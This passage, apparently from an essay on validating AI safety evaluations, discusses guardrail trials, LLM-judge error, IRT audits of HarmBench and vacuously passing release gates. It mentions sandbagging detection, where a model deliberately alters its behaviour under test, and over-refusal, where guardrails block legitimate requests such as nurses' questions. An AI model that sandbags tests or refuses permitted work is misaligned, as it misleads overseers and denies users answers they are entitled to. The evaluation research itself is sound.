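Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim instead of the score. They first ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. They then ask whether the claim is about the same property that the tester measured, and whether the inference from the measurement to the claim relies on a construct. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions concerns another criterion, and is reasonable because the two kinds of problem overlap enough. The claim that it reasons like a human expert concerns a construct that includes common sense and adaptability, which the Olympiad doesn't test.

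The claim that a guardrail "blocks requests like the ones in this file" is about a criterion, while the claim that it "recognises malicious intent" is about a construct. A developer might argue that because the guardrail blocked requests about explosives, it recognises malicious intent and will therefore block requests about poisons. Both inferences need evidence. Testing the guardrail directly on requests about poisons requires no theory of intent and would usually take less work.

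Salaudeen and colleagues use five forms of validity to identify the evidence a claim needs, though not every claim needs all five. Content, criterion and construct validity go back to the psychologists' committee of the 1950s. Criterion validity includes both predictive and concurrent validity. The other two forms are external validity, which is whether the result holds in other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the result. Salaudeen and colleagues also argue against discarding a test that fails to support its designers' intended claim, because it may support a narrower one. Freiesleben and Zezulka's fourth step has the same effect, and they describe the two frameworks as closely related. Their framework is more useful for finding which step of an argument fails, because it attaches conditions to each step, while the list of five forms is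 better for noticing that a whole kind of evidence is missing.

### Six links for a guardrail trial

Neither framework quite fits a guardrail trial, so the chain below is an adaptation. It keeps Kane's four inferences and adds two links, execution and attribution. Execution is added because a customer may have reason to doubt that the advertised guardrail ran, while a college can usually see that the student sat the test. Attribution is added because a guardrail is claimed to make a difference, and showing that takes a comparison, which an algebra score describing one student does not need.

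| Link | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The named guardrail ran with the stated version and settings, and the records are complete and intact | Hashes deposited with another party, attestation, logs that match a record the developer doesn't control |
| Scoring | The verdict on each response is correct | A written definition of harm; careful human grading of a random sample, including responses that the judge passed as safe |
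| Generalization | Other requests of the same kind, or another run, would give about the same result | A sampling plan, requests that the developer did not use for tuning, enough independent cases, repeated runs |
| Attribution | The guardrail caused the difference in harmful responses | Runs with and without the guardrail on the same requests, with the same model, settings and period |
| Extrapolation | The result carries over to the real users, attackers and systems | Tests on real traffic, attackers who adapt to the guardrail, further languages, monitoring after release |
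| Decision | Relying on the guardrail is better than the alternatives | Estimates of the harm prevented and of the cost of false alarms, who bears each, and what other safeguards would achieve |

Conceptualization falls partly under scoring, because the judge's definition of "harmful" may differ from the harm that people care about, and partly under extrapolation, so it has no link of its own here. Predictability would matter only if a developer claimed that no guardrail could do better.

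Defenders of checkability care most about the checks that support the execution link. Every later link relies on these checks, but each also needs its own support. A safety case has a similar structure, with a claim about deployment at the top and the evidence below it.

### Following one trial along the chain

Suppose a company adds a guardrail to a chatbot and sends it 1,000 harmful requests. An LLM judge marks 40 responses as harmful, and the company reports that the chatbot is 96% safe. The hashes match, the totals agree with the logs, and attestation confirms that the advertised guardrail ran.

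The company also reports a 95% confidence interval of 94.6% to 97.0%. It used the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions. With p as the observed share of harmful responses, n as the number of requests and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval for the harmful share are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.04 and n = 1,000, this gives 3.0% to 5.4%, and subtracting from 100% gives the company's figures. The interval accounts for chance in which 1,000 requests were drawn, but not for any other possible source of error.

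#### Scoring

Suppose the judge detects only 60% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. The 40 responses it flagged are then 60% of the harmful ones, so the true number is about 67 (40 / 0.6). The chatbot therefore gave safe responses to 93.3% of the requests, which is outside the company's interval. If the 60% is exact, dividing both ends of the interval for the harmful share by 0.6 gives a corrected range of 91.0% to 95.1% for the safe share.

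Collecting more data would give readers less reason to suspect the company's estimate. With 100,000 requests and 4,000 flagged responses, the interval would shrink to between 95.9% and 96.1%, but the true figure would still be 93.3%.

The correction becomes less certain if the judge also raises false alarms. Let p now be the true share of harmful responses, s the share of harmful responses that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The flagged share q is

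q = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.6 and f = 0, p is 6.7%. If f is 1%, p falls to 5.1%, and if f is 4%, p is zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 40 flags. When harmful responses are rare, a small change in the judge's false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. So the company has to grade some of the 960 unflagged responses as well as the 40 flagged ones. A later section reports how often real judges err.

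#### Generalization

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this link as a problem of statistical estimation. The empirical error is the average loss over the cases in the test,

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ

where, in this trial, ℓᵢ is 1 if the response to request i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The expected error R is the average loss over the whole population from which the requests came. The law of large numbers ensures that R̂ approaches R as n grows, provided that the system is independent of the test data and that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Each of these provisos can fail without leaving any trace in the totals.

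If the company tuned the guardrail on the same 1,000 requests, the guardrail isn't independent of the test data. It may have learned the peculiarities of those requests, which would make the interval too narrow or put it in the wrong place. Reusing a test set doesn't always invalidate the inference, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, but the guaranteed margin of error can become much wider. The company would then need a larger test set or, more simply, a fresh one.

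Independent draws are harder to get than they look. Suppose the company wrote 50 templates and produced 20 versions of each. If the guardrail misses one version it will probably miss others, so 1,000 requests carry less information than the number suggests. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If each group has m members and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

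n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95. A Wilson interval for 95 requests at the same 4% unsafe rate runs from 90.0% to 98.5% safe, about three and a half times as wide as the one in the kit. Readers can calculate this if the kit includes the requests and their templates, which is another reason to publish them.

No one can directly test the assumption that the cases come from one distribution, either. Freiesleben and Zezulka use it to guide data collection and to limit which population the estimate describes. If five employees wrote all the requests, the estimate describes requests that those employees would write. Applying it to anyone else's requests is extrapolation, and a larger sample from the same five people won't help justify it.

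#### Attribution

Readers of "96% safe" may well credit the guardrail with all of the safe responses. To measure the guardrail's effect, the company has to run the chatbot without it. Suppose the unguarded chatbot gives truly harmful responses to 100 of the same 1,000 requests. The guardrail then prevents about 33 of those 100 harmful responses, and the other 900 responses were harmless without it.

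The same judge would have flagged about 60 responses without the guardrail and 40 with it. That is also a fall of one third, because the judge's misses cancel out as long as it misses the same share of harmful responses in both arms. A comparison can therefore be more trustworthy than either of the numbers in it. But the misses don't cancel out if the judge and the guardrail overlook the same kinds of harmful response, such as answers that read like fiction. Those answers would make up a larger share of the harmful responses that get past the guardrail, so the judge would miss a larger share of harmful responses in the guarded arm, and the guardrail would look more effective than it is.

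The design of the trial also affects how precisely it measures the guardrail's effect. If the two arms use separate samples of requests, the fall from 60 flags to 40 has a 95% margin of error of about 19, so the data are compatible with a guardrail that does almost nothing. If the company saves the unguarded responses and runs the guardrail over them, it can count the 20 flagged responses that the guardrail stopped, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 31. Recording which request produced which result takes little work and makes the interval about half as wide. Reusing the same responses also prevents the refund company's mistake of changing the model between arms.

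#### Extrapolation

Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million real requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests, the same number as in the trial. If the failure rate is also the same, the company should expect 67 harmful responses. If the rate is three times as high, the company should expect 200.

Nothing in the kit helps to choose between 67 and 200. Real attackers can try again after a refusal, pass on what worked and write in languages the trial left out. The trial included none of this, so its records can't be used to estimate the effect. The share of harmful requests is also an assumption. If it were 1 in 1,000, all of these numbers would be ten times as large.

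The 200 harmful responses also affect the attribution link. They are twice as many as the unguarded chatbot produced in the trial, but that doesn't mean the guardrail has done harm, because the requests that get past it more often may also be ones that the unguarded chatbot handles badly. The company can't work out how many harmful responses the guardrail prevents in real use from the one third in the trial alone. It needs to compare the chatbot with and without the guardrail on real requests, or at least on a realistic sample.

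#### Decision

Suppose the guardrail also wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. The trial of 1,000 harmful requests couldn't have measured this rate, which requires a separate test on harmless ones. Almost all of the 10 million real requests are harmless, so the guardrail wrongly blocks about 200,000. If it prevents 33 harmful responses over the same period, users lose about 6,000 legitimate answers for each harmful response prevented.

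Whether that is worthwhile depends on what "harmful" covers, not on the confidence interval or the judge's accuracy. Few people would object to 6,000 interruptions if they prevented a response that gave usable help with a weapon, but most would object if they only prevented an insult.

The three decision conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka take from Kane raise further questions that an accurate trial doesn't settle. The 200,000 blocked requests might come disproportionately from one group, such as nurses who ask about overdoses. The guardrail could also have systemic effects, such as leading the company to dismiss its human reviewers.

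The reported 96% now amounts to a reduction of about a third in harmful responses under test conditions, with a drawback that was missing from the kit. Yet every record in the kit is still correct, and the judge did flag 40 of the 1,000 responses.

### How much work the view demands, and who picks the claim

All this takes a lot of work, with no obvious end, because each check brings in new assumptions. When the company hires people to check the judge by grading a sample of responses, somebody then has to ask whether those people grade correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that their framework demands a lot of researchers, and that even stating the intended inference can be hard.

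Kane anticipated this regress and argued that nobody has to follow it. Scientists accept most of their assumptions until they have a specific reason to doubt one. A psychologist who measures reaction times with an electronic timer may check that the timer works, but doesn't first re-establish the physics behind it. Similarly, a developer should test the most problematic assumptions, take the rest for granted and stop once the argument is, in Kane's words, "good enough for the present". A new challenge can reopen the question at any time. In the chatbot trial, this would mean putting little effort into further hashes and much more into the judge and realistic attackers.

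This deals with the regress but leaves open who decides which assumptions are problematic. A developer who wants to sell a guardrail has a strong incentive to treat its own judge as unproblematic. Kane recommends outside criticism as a way to find hidden assumptions, but critics need the published records that defenders of checkability ask for. If a developer keeps the responses secret, nobody else can test the scoring link, so the advice to concentrate on the weakest link is of little use to customers.

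A different worry is that the developer also chooses the claim. Kane holds that data don't determine their own interpretation. The same questions about reading passages could be used to measure skill at answering such questions, reading comprehension, verbal aptitude or intelligence, and the developer decides which interpretation to propose. The less a claim asserts, the easier it is to validate. The chatbot company could claim only that its judge flagged 40 of 1,000 responses, which would be hard to dispute but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to use the chatbot.

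Kane replies that ambitious claims are harder to support but also tend to be more useful. A developer who retreats to a weak claim therefore gives up most of what made the test worth running. Making the claim vague doesn't help either. In his other 2013 article on the subject, Kane holds that an interpretation that is not well defined does not count as valid, and that an argument has to be complete and coherent as well as plausible. If the company says that its trial justifies releasing the chatbot, an argument that skips extrapolation is incomplete, however strong the rest is. And since validating an interpretation doesn't validate a use, proving the weak claim doesn't count towards proving the strong one.

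These replies work well against a developer who publicly states the strong claim, but less well against one who publishes only the weak claim and leaves customers to infer the strong one. Kane's rules don't require a developer to say what a score is for. The customer or regulator would have to name the use and ask for the argument that supports it, and they are often badly placed to produce it themselves. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about benchmarks, whose users mostly did not build them and so have no control over many of the conditions. A hospital that buys the chatbot can work out the consequences of a false alarm, but it cannot regrade responses it has never seen.

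Narrowing a claim is often honest, and both frameworks for machine learning recommend it, but the decision based on the claim should narrow too. Suppose the company finds that its requests were all in English. If it then releases the chatbot only to English speakers, the claim and the use still match. If it changes one sentence in the kit and releases the chatbot everywhere, the narrower claim protects the company from criticism but doesn't help its users.

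Some critics think validity should not cover decisions. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for what a score means and support for using it are separate concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held back theory and practice. He would say that the chatbot company might have good evidence for a one-third reduction but no adequate defence of its decision to rely on the guardrail. Kane would say that the same company had a sound interpretation and an unsupported use. They disagree about what "validity" covers, but both would ask the company for the same missing evidence about false alarms and real attackers, so their disagreement matters little to the reader of an evidence kit.

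Borsboom objects more fundamentally that supporting inferences is the wrong test of validity, because people can support all sorts of inferences from a score without showing that it measures anything. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts complementary, since one is about what validity is and the other is about how to establish it. But none of the six links requires "resistance to misuse" to be a real attribute of the chatbot. The company could estimate its 67 harmful responses just as well if the phrase were only a label for a list of requests.

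## The view that the measured attribute must exist

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) call a test valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions for temperature, because temperature is real and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. On this view, the chatbot company's test measures resistance to misuse only if chatbots really differ in that resistance and those differences make some score higher than others.

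### Existence and causation

Cronbach and Meehl told testers to work out how a construct relates to other constructs and to check those relations. Borsboom and colleagues think this misdirects validation research, which they want to study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores. Suppose the refund guardrail's score correlates with expert attackers' ratings and with the size of the underlying model. Both correlations could hold for a guardrail that reacts to the word "ignore". To rule this out, the developer has to find out how the guardrail gets from an incoming email to a decision.

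AI developers have an advantage here over psychologists, who cannot copy a student and change one trait. Developers can copy a guardrail, train the copy to spot hidden instructions better, and see whether its score rises across the whole test.

The definition also makes validity a property of the test, while Messick and Kane attach it to interpretations and the arguments for them. Suppose that in March a developer has a well-supported argument that its test measures the detection of malicious instructions, and in June somebody discovers that the guardrails were recognising a shared template. Kane could say that the interpretation was reasonable in March and has since failed. On the 2004 definition, the test was never valid for that attribute, and only people's beliefs about it changed. A test could also be valid before anyone had made a case for it. The objection to Kane is that whether a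 test measures something does not depend on how well people can argue that it does.

The definition gives little help with making that case. An earlier paper, *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003), separates what it means for a test to be valid from how people can know that it is, how they can investigate it and when they should use the scores. The paper deals only with the first question, which is compatible with Freiesleben and Zezulka's proposal that Borsboom's account and Kane's are complementary.

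The proposal works well for claims that name an attribute. The assumption that the attribute exists and causes the scores becomes part of Kane's chain and needs evidence like any other. But the proposal doesn't fully reconcile the two sides. Borsboom and colleagues presented their definition as superior to the existing theory, not as a supplement to it. Kane can also call a modest claim about a count or a rate valid when there is no underlying attribute, a case to which the 2004 definition doesn't apply.

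### Looking for "harmful refusal"

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the definition to HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford that scores language models on five safety datasets. They looked for an attribute they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating prompts. It is a strong candidate for a real attribute because developers deliberately train models to refuse such prompts. The name is their own, but four of the five datasets could plausibly target it.

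Three of those four datasets were saturated, meaning nearly every model passed nearly every item. Mean pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94. Such datasets might still separate weaker models, but they can't show much about why the models tested here differ, because their scores are so similar.

That left HarmBench, where the mean pass rate was 0.67. After dropping two items, Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 items. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 place the request in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

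#### How item response theory separates difficulty from a second attribute

If models fail the copyright items more often than the standard ones, there are two possible reasons. The copyright items might draw on a different attribute, or they might draw on the same attribute and simply be harder. Pass rates can't distinguish these. Item response theory (IRT) can help, because it estimates the difficulty of every item together with the ability of every test-taker. In its two-parameter form, the probability that language model i passes item j is

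P(pass) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. On an item with a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a single result on that item is weak evidence about which model is more able.

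The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and adds up their contributions:

P(pass) = σ(Σₖ aⱼₖ(θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ))

Each k is a dimension, a statistical axis along which the models differ. If every model does worse on the copyright items, one dimension with higher difficulties for those items is enough to explain the results. But if some models pass the standard items and fail the copyright ones, others do the reverse, and still others pass or fail both, then no single ability can predict both sets of results, and a second dimension is necessary.

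#### One dimension against several

For each of five random splits, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and guessing the overall pass rate of 67% every time would score about 0.63.

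| Statistical model | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Equal discrimination for all items | 1 | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter plus a minimum pass probability for each item | 1 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory, any item may depend on any dimension | 2 | 0.287 |
| Standard, contextual and copyright | 3 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench's seven harm domains | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322 and the three-dimensional one 0.258, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-dimensional model did better in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-dimensional one, which predicts about as well but is more complicated. Exploratory models with two to ten dimensions all scored between 0.28 and 0.29, so one dimension is too few, but the data don't show how many there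 are.

The 0.470 in the top row makes one dimension look worse than it is. The two-parameter model includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so if fitted well, it could not do worse on the responses used for fitting. It did much worse even on those responses, which suggests that the fitting procedure went wrong. The conclusion doesn't depend on this row, because with equal discrimination throughout, going from one dimension to three still reduced the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

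Copyright might account for most of this. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. This has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. The abilities behind the standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at only 0.451 and 0.603 with copyright.

So Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison. A model with two dimensions, one for standard items and one for contextual items, scored 0.278, against 0.293 for a one-dimensional model, and was again better in all five splits. The gain is real but small, about one percentage point in the typical probability. The comparison is also slightly lenient, because the one-dimensional model was the two-parameter version that had done badly on the full set. They had a good reason to use that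 version, since it isolates the effect of the second dimension, but a comparison with the other one-dimensional models would also have been useful. They say that the result does not establish two distinct attributes. A general tendency to refuse, combined with some models' extra difficulty with long scenarios, would also fit the result.

### Equally able models that score differently

If a model's answers depend only on its ability to refuse harmful requests, two models with the same ability should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. When they don't, psychometricians call this differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics question about cricket might be harder for students who have never seen the game than for equally able students who have.

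Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the developers only within each band, using the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. For one item, it is

α = Σₛ(Aₛ·Dₛ / Nₛ) / Σₛ(Bₛ·Cₛ / Nₛ)

where Aₛ and Bₛ are the numbers of OpenAI models in band s that pass and fail, Cₛ and Dₛ are the same for Anthropic, and Nₛ is their total. A ratio of 1 means that matched models have equal odds of passing. If six of seven OpenAI models and one of four Anthropic models in a single band passed an item, the ratio for that band would be (6 × 3) / (1 × 1), or 18.

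With 398 items, some ratios will be extreme by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer differences and noted the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those. Thirteen items met this threshold, but only one did when they matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. A second method, which treated ability as a continuous number, flagged 17 items at first and two when the three abilities were separated.

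A combined score could produce this pattern even if nothing is unusual about the items. Suppose one developer's models are stricter about copyright and the other's are stricter about direct requests. Their totals may match, but the models will still differ on particular items. Matching them on copyright ability alone removes that difference.

The drop from 13 to one is less steep under a looser cutoff that treats each item separately. That cutoff flagged 94 items with the single score and 50 with the three separate scores, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Matching on separate scores may also hide real differences between developers, because it estimates ability from the same items it then tests. Stewart and colleagues warn about this, and two cybercrime items still stood out when they matched models within the seven harm domains. A comparison of closed and open models produced no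 flags under the strict cutoff, although their average pass rates were 0.776 and 0.507. A large gap in average scores is therefore compatible with items that work the same way for both groups.

### What the audit can and cannot reject

Stewart and colleagues conclude that nobody should read the HarmBench score as a measure of a single attribute, harmful refusal. The evidence for that is good, at least for this set of models and this way of scoring them. They also write that they tested whether the attribute exists, but the data cannot show whether it does. Harmful refusal might be real, and HarmBench might mix it with memorisation, just as a bathroom scale mixes a person's weight with that of their clothes.

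Stewart and colleagues' test is also stricter than the definition it comes from. Borsboom and colleagues require variation in the attribute to cause variation in the scores, but their definition doesn't explicitly rule out other causes. Stewart and colleagues ask whether harmful refusal *alone* drives the responses. That requirement is sensible for comparing models on the attribute, because otherwise a model can score better by having memorised fewer books. But a score could fail this test and still meet the two conditions of the 2004 definition, or pass it without meeting them. Stewart and colleagues didn't test causation, arguing that this was unnecessary once the single-attribute reading had failed.

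Finding just one dimension wouldn't have proved much either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that statistical factors extracted from capability benchmarks are often proxies for model size. Size exists and affects scores, so such a test might be a valid measure of size under the 2004 definition, but that would be a poor reason to say it measures reasoning.

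The verdicts are another weak point. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, scored every response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only when both gave it full marks. Both judges are also among the 81 models under test. If the judges recognise refusals less reliably in long scenarios, and recognise some models' refusals less reliably than others', the judging alone could create a "contextual" dimension. The audit did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring program, so its conclusions apply to the leaderboard's version of the test.

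The 81 models are not a random sample, and they are not independent, because models from the same developer share training methods. This could also inflate the differences between developers. The newest dated model is from November 2025, and later models might show a different pattern. HarmBench could also become saturated.

### Two wider studies

One dataset can't establish whether safety tests in general have this problem. Two other groups compared many benchmarks, and they approached the question differently.

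In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities such as reasoning. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because of saturation and four because the scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. They grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure, then checked for convergent validity, which requires tests of the same concept to agree, and discriminant validity, which requires tests of different concepts to agree less. Both criteria go back to the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske.

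Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked the models alike. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't, and many of their correlations were near or below zero for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. An analysis of individual responses gave a similar result. Desai and colleagues predicted held-out responses using either one ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass receives a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Using separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for two benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for two of the same safety concept.

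They also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must then say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks is 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

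In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used fewer benchmarks and more models. They collected responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for factors that would explain the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

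Both groups found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In the Institute's study, abilities on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at around −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. This is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that a real attribute underlies refusal scores, but the attribute looks like a general reluctance to answer. A guardrail could score well on harmful requests by being more reluctant to answer, without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

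The two papers interpret the opposition between refusal and over-refusal differently. Desai and colleagues say that the two need separate abilities, since separating them improved AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues place them at opposite ends of one factor. The improvement in AUC doesn't show which reading is right, because Desai and colleagues' shared-ability model can't represent an inverse relationship, so it would fit badly even if both kinds of benchmark measured the same reluctance in opposite directions.

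#### Attributes or scoring methods?

Campbell and Fiske worried that two tests might agree because they used the same method. Desai and colleagues found signs of this when they predicted the similarity of two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they classed formats only as LLM judges or everything else, the effect of sharing a format rose to 0.526 and the effect of sharing a concept disappeared.

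That finding casts doubt on the Institute's three factors, which match types of scoring exactly. Language models score all four benchmarks in the refusal group. String matching, which looks for set phrases, scores both in the contextual harm group. The two in the truthfulness group use a classifier and a text-similarity measure. The groups match the benchmarks' stated purposes less well. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer is in the truthfulness group and AdvBench is in the contextual harm group.

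Scoring methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they don't readily account for the strong negative correlations inside the refusal group, which a reluctance to answer explains easily. But rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would be a good test of the other two factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of statistical patterns and don't claim to have found three real attributes. They also say that they can't cleanly decide between two dimensions and three from their data.

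They do firmly reject the idea of a single safety ability, so their results agree with the HarmBench audit on the main point. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also treat safety benchmarks as covering varied harms rather than one underlying competence. However, these confirmations are not independent, because the audit, the 56-benchmark study and the Institute's study all include HarmBench, and the last two share several other benchmarks.

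The Institute's study also appears to conflict with the audit, because it gives each model one HarmBench ability and the audit says that one isn't enough. The conflict probably matters less than it seems. The Institute's study used 296 HarmBench items, close to the 298 that remain in the audit after removing the copyright items, so it most likely left those items out. The audit's own case against a single dimension is much weaker without them.

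#### Uses that don't require a real attribute

IRT is useful even to people who doubt that its "abilities" are real. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, each chosen based on a model's earlier answers, could estimate the full score on several benchmarks at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. They also used IRT to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal.

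The experiments used models prompted to be especially cautious, either on every item or only on some. At a 10% false alarm rate, the check for improbable patterns caught 90% to 97% of the cases where the model was cautious on some items, but only 35% of those where it was cautious on every item. Adding a comparison with the model's past ability raised detection to between 94% and 97% in all conditions. These models were following a prompt, so one trained to evade the checks could be harder to catch. An auditor could use these methods to check that a company still serves a model that behaves like the one tested, but the methods don't establish what the test measures.

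### When a total is enough

Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. Desai and colleagues mention it as a composite whose parts need not correlate with each other. Because the signs make up the score, staff can justify acting on a low total without meeting Borsboom's requirement that an underlying attribute causes the signs. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a composite can rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

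A guardrail's total can work in the same way. If requests fall into several families, the expected loss from those that get through is

L = Σₖ wₖ·mₖ·cₖ

where wₖ is the share of requests in family k, mₖ is the share of that family that the guardrail misses and cₖ is the cost of a miss. None of these terms refers to an attribute of the guardrail. A company that knows them can choose the guardrail with the lowest loss, whether or not "resistance to misuse" exists.

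Choosing a guardrail requires knowing its miss rate for each family of attacks, which a single pass rate doesn't show. Suppose two refund guardrails are each tested on 300 attack emails, 100 from each of three families, and each lets through 12. The first misses four in each family, while the second misses 12 in the third family and none elsewhere. If real attacks have the same mix and every wrong refund costs the same, the two guardrails perform equally well. If 80% of real attacks come from the third family, the first guardrail still misses 4%, but the second misses 9.6%. Attackers who discover the second guardrail's weakness have an incentive to send more emails from the third family.

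Whoever combines benchmarks also has to choose their weights deliberately. An unweighted average counts a behaviour three times if three benchmarks test it, and it can cancel out scores that point in opposite directions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues demonstrated this with three refusal benchmarks, one of which rewards answering. Rankings from 25 selected items correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the plain average. When they reversed that benchmark's scores so that all three pointed the same way, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is a better summary of how readily models refuse, but it would be a strange measure of safety, because it rewards models for refusing harmless requests.

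This reply succeeds for the claims in a guardrail trial that are about counts and rates. "Unauthorised refunds fell from 60 to 12 on these 300 emails" does not require the measured attribute to exist, and neither does the chatbot company's estimate that its guardrail prevented a third of the harmful responses in the trial. Nor does "this guardrail would cost us less than that one", provided the company states the mix of cases and the costs, and has evidence that both match real use.

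The reply does not justify the claim that a guardrail recognises malicious intent, or the claim that it is more resistant to misuse than its rival when the only evidence is a higher total score. It also does not justify predicting how the guardrail will handle requests about poisons from how it handles requests about explosives, because a total score on the explosives requests is no evidence that anything in the guardrail affects both.

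## Whether a passed check shows that anything was examined

The claim that unauthorised refunds fell from 60 to 12 on 300 emails depends on the runs having taken place as the kit describes (the execution link of the chain), but not on any theory about what makes a guardrail resistant to attack. Most readers will rely on the kit's own checks to confirm that the runs took place this way. These checks are typically a script that recomputes the totals, compares the files and prints "PASS", but some such scripts also print "PASS" when they have examined nothing.

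### A gate that passed without running its checks

A release gate is an automatic test that a new version of a program has to pass before it ships. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes one for a system that detected specified conditions in industrial telemetry, meaning stored, time-stamped sensor readings. The gate had two cases that tested for false alarms, in which the detector should stay silent, and eight that tested consistency. On the run that Jeon analyses, the gate ran neither of the false-alarm cases and only six of the consistency cases, but still reported a pass. It went on passing new versions in this state for about two weeks.

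The trouble began with a database that nothing had initialised. A setup step caught the error, printed a warning and carried on. Each case that needed the database then recorded that it was unavailable, which was true. To reach its verdict, the gate took only the cases that had produced a result and counted the violations among them. If R is the set of those cases and vᵢ is 1 when case i shows a violation, the rule was

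pass if Σ vᵢ = 0, summing over the cases i in R

The rule passes when R is empty, because the sum over an empty set is zero. "Every case that ran was fine" is true if no case ran, which logicians call a vacuous truth. A second rule joined the results with a logical "and", then failed the build only if the answer was "false". This rule would also pass an empty set, because with no results the program produced a value meaning "no answer" instead of "false". The only outward sign of a problem was that the run took just 48 seconds, because much of the work never happened.

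How much a pass should reassure anybody depends on how likely the check was to pass anyway. Let p be the probability of a fault before the check, s the share of faulty systems that the check flags, and f the share of sound ones that it flags by mistake. After a pass, the probability of a fault is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If no case ran, s and f are both zero and the answer is p, exactly what it was before.

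A partly completed check gives some information, but less than its violation count suggests. If a check was meant to cover N cases, completed n and found V violations, the true number of violations across all N cases lies between V and V + (N − n). Suppose 30 of the refund company's 300 guarded runs crashed, and the kit counted 12 unauthorised refunds among the rest. The true rate could be anything from 4% to 14%. It is 4% only if every crashed run would have been harmless. The company can't assume that, because unusual attack emails may be the ones that crash the system.

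### The third verdict and the expected count

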